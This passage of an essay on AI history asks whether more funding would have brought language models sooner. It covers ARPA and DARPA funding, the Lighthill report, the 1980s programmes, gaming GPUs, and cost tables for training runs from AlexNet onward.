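The retreat probably made little difference to when human-like AI arrived. McCarthy recalled that the early projects had two or three people each and no computer of their own, and the computers of 1960 were far too slow for the methods that eventually worked. By the 1990s IBM had reversed its view of publicity and paid for special chess chips because beating a world champion would bring prestige.

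### Defence money and the Lighthill report

From 1962 the US defence department's research agency, ARPA (later DARPA), paid for most American work on AI. *Review of The Question of Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, 1989) credits this to the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, who ran the agency's computing office, and to luck, because ARPA had new money to spend just as AI researchers were ready to ask for it. McCarthy thought the field would have grown much more slowly if committees of physicists and biologists had decided what to fund.

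Around 1970 the agency began to ask for practical results. The Mansfield Amendment of 1969 had limited the defence department to research with a direct military use. The National Research Council found that funding for the leading laboratories hardly fell, but that they had to justify it more often.

In 1971 DARPA began a speech recognition programme, which it funded at $3 million a year for five years. It then ended the programme, even though one system had come close to the programme's goals and may have exceeded them. James and Janet Baker, who had worked on the programme, took their statistical method to IBM. There it could recognise sentences from a vocabulary of 1,000 words, but a mainframe needed about an hour for each sentence, roughly a thousand times too long for dictation. The Bakers later founded Dragon Systems. In late 1993 they saw that desktop computers would soon be fast enough,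 and in 1997 they released a program for continuous dictation with a vocabulary of 23,000 words. More money in 1976 might have improved the method sooner, but it would not have made desktop computers fast enough to run it.

In Britain the Science Research Council asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill to assess AI, and published his report in 1973. According to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), he approved of factory automation and of using computers to study the brain and the mind, but dismissed research on AI for its own sake. In *What is science for?* (2020), Agar uses Lighthill's papers to show that the council had steered him before he began, and argues that he had always believed the best research stays close to practical problems.

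Lighthill also argued that in programs for proving theorems, a "combinatorial explosion" was "rapidly cancelling out any advantages from increase in computer power". If every step of a proof can go ten ways, a computer ten times as fast can search only one step further. For the methods he examined, this was a good reason not to buy bigger computers. The argument does not apply in the same way to learning from data, but nobody in 1973 could have shown him a learning program that made good use of a machine ten times as fast.

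McCarthy wrote that the report began a dry period for AI funding in Britain. Its effect in the United States is disputed. The National Research Council links it to a defence department review and a shift of money away from robotics, but also quotes Saul Amarel, who later headed DARPA's computing office, as saying that the report "didn't affect this country".

### A billion dollars in the 1980s

Two large programmes of the 1980s come closest to testing whether more money would have been enough. In 1982 Japan's trade ministry started the Fifth Generation project, which spent a few hundred million dollars over ten years on building parallel computers for logic programs. The next year DARPA announced its Strategic Computing Program and planned to spend $1 billion over ten years. DARPA wanted an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, a self-driving vehicle for the army and a system to help the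 navy manage air battles.

US federal spending on AI, including Strategic Computing, rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988 and totaled more than $1 billion over the five years. The contractors had trouble meeting their targets, either because the AI did not work well enough or because they could not fit it into larger systems. The Fifth Generation project built its parallel machines, but few people wanted them, and ordinary workstations were catching up.

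Both programmes relied mainly on logic and hand-written rules, as most AI researchers did. A small part of the American money went to neural networks, including the Warp computer that learned to follow roads. The failures are therefore good evidence that money could not make logic and hand-written rules work, but they tell us little about what it would have done for machine learning.

In 1991, the US government could have afforded the hardware to do the arithmetic for GPT-2, but it had no reason to buy it. Ten thousand of the CNAPS boards then available could have done the arithmetic in a year. At the price assumed earlier, they would have cost a tenth of what the government spent on AI from 1984 to 1988.

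### How video games paid for AI chips

Graphics processors avoided the problems of other specialized chips because millions of people wanted them. Video game players bought each new generation of graphics card, and their money paid for the design of the next. The arithmetic used to draw moving scenes also happens to suit neural networks.

Games also made the chips more flexible. Studios wanted to program their own lighting and surfaces, so in the early 2000s manufacturers let them run small programs on the graphics processor. Researchers could then use these processors for calculations unrelated to graphics.

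If a chip costs $80 million to design and ten million gamers buy it, each of them pays $8 towards the design. If only a thousand neural-network researchers had wanted such a chip in 2005 (the number is a guess), each would have had to pay $80,000. AlexNet was instead trained on two gaming cards that sold for about $500 each.

Chip makers began to design for neural networks in earnest only after deep learning had become a business. Hooker cites an estimate that a chip pays for itself only if people use it for the same purpose for more than three years. In 1995, nobody could have counted on enough lasting demand for multiplying large tables of numbers to justify a special chip. By the mid-2010s, companies could safely expect that demand to last, and Google's own needs were enough to justify one.

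### Why nobody ordered a language model

Dynomight argues that uncertainty caused the delay, and begins by comparing language models with the Moon landing. In 1961 engineers knew the physics of getting a spacecraft to the Moon and what its crew would need to survive, and the US government knew how much it wanted to succeed. Researchers working on language models in 2000 did not know how to make them much better, what that would cost, how long it would take or how good the result would be. The National Research Council similarly contrasts Apollo, which was mainly engineering on an established scientific base, with Strategic Computing, which needed fundamental advances.

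An invented example shows how such doubts add up. Suppose that a sponsor in 2005 can pay $30 million for one training run of 10²¹ FLOP, and that success would be worth $300 million. The run is worth trying if it has more than a 10 per cent chance of success. The sponsor thinks there is one chance in four that predicting text is the right approach, and one in two that the researchers can get such a large network to learn. The compute needed could equally well be any power of ten from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁷, so 10²¹ is enough in four cases out of ten. The chance of success is

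0.25 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.05,

or 5 per cent, and the sponsor declines. A failed run would also have taught little, because nobody could have told whether the approach was wrong or the network too small.

Dynomight imagines people who have rebuilt the technology of 2005 after a catastrophe and remember one fact about language models, that 10²¹ FLOP is enough to train a useful one. He thinks they would build one earlier than we did, though he calls this debatable. Knowing the FLOP figure would remove almost all of the sponsor's doubt, even though it doesn't include any of the method.

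This seems right but incomplete, because GPT-2 had little value in itself. It was interesting mainly as a sign of what a larger model might do, and in 2005, training its successor, GPT-3, would have taken about a decade on ten supercomputers. A sponsor who wanted a product would have had to believe that several steps would all work.

People could also have reduced the uncertainty cheaply. The smallest training runs that Gundlach and colleagues used to draw their curves for the LSTM and the transformer took 10¹⁶ FLOP. A good desktop computer of 2005, at about five billion FLOP a second, could have done a run of that size in 23 days, and a hundred of them could have done one twenty times larger in about a week. The LSTM was already eight years old by then. A university could therefore have found that the loss falls steadily as compute grows, and estimated how far a much larger run would lower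 it. Nobody thought to do this for such networks, so part of the uncertainty came from a missing idea. Even with a forecast of the loss, a sponsor would not have known what the model would be able to do.

### Spending on training runs since 2012

The next table estimates the computing cost of some well-known training runs. It assumes the price of a FLOP fell smoothly from Titan's in 2012 to that of a rented H100 in 2026. The figures leave out staff, experiments and failed runs, which can cost more than the final run.

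| Model | Year | FLOP | Computing cost in 2026 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | $56 |
| AlphaGo | 2016 | 1.9 × 10²¹ | $59,000 |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 × 10²¹ | $22,000 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | $2.5 million |
| PaLM | 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | $10 million |
| Run that MIT FutureTech priced | 2026 | 10²⁶ | $105 million |

From AlexNet to the last row, spending grew about 2.8-fold a year, doubling roughly every eight months. Dividing MIT FutureTech's yearly growth in compute by the yearly fall in price gives a similar rate, 3.1-fold. If the 2026 run really used a tenth as much compute, spending since AlexNet would have grown 2.4-fold a year.

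The step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 fits Dynomight's view that results attract money. A year after GPT-2, OpenAI spent about a hundred times as much on GPT-3. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, five months after OpenAI announced GPT-2, although GPT-2 was surely not its only reason.

The estimate for GPT-2 also suggests that cheap hardware made sponsors' doubts matter less. In 2019 a small team could train the model for $22,000 without convincing anyone outside the laboratory. In 2005 the same run would have cost about $4 million on the price curve between ENIAC and Titan. On BlueGene/L it would have cost about $36 million, if we spread the machine's $290 million price over five years, and someone would have had to ask a government for that much money.

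### When more money would have helped

The same price curves show what a sponsor would have had to pay in each period for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Year | Price in 2026 dollars | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | $400,000 trillion | over 3,000 times the world's yearly output today |
| 1990 | $100 trillion | nearly a year of the world's output today |
| 2005 | $200 billion | two thirds of the Apollo programme |
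| 2012 | $12 billion | a twenty-fifth of the Apollo programme |
| 2017 | $2 billion | under a hundredth of the Apollo programme |

Until about 1990, no budget would have been enough to build a model like those of 2026 by any method now known. More research funding might have produced some of the ideas behind these models sooner, since demonstrating backpropagation took only a few minutes of computer time, but building the models would still have required better hardware.

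In the 2000s, a programme as expensive as Apollo, which cost about $300 billion in today's money, could perhaps have paid for the computing. Based on the price curve, it could have afforded the run by about 2004. BlueGene/L's actual price implies that the run would have cost nearly $2 trillion in 2005, which would move the date closer to 2009. On either date, the sponsor would still have needed methods that did not exist. Given what was known at the time, the money would have done more good spent on many small experiments.

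From 2012 a large company could have afforded the run, but until 2017 it would have had to use an LSTM or something similar. Gundlach and colleagues' curves suggest that, at that scale, an LSTM needs thousands of times as much compute as a transformer to reach the same result, so the extra money would have bought far less than it did later.

The argument that a lack of investment delayed AI is strongest for the short period after the transformer appeared. In 2017, the computing for a training run the size of GPT-3's would have cost about $7 million, which many companies could have paid, and enough training text was available. If one of them had been confident that a larger model would be much better, it might have built GPT-3 two or three years sooner.
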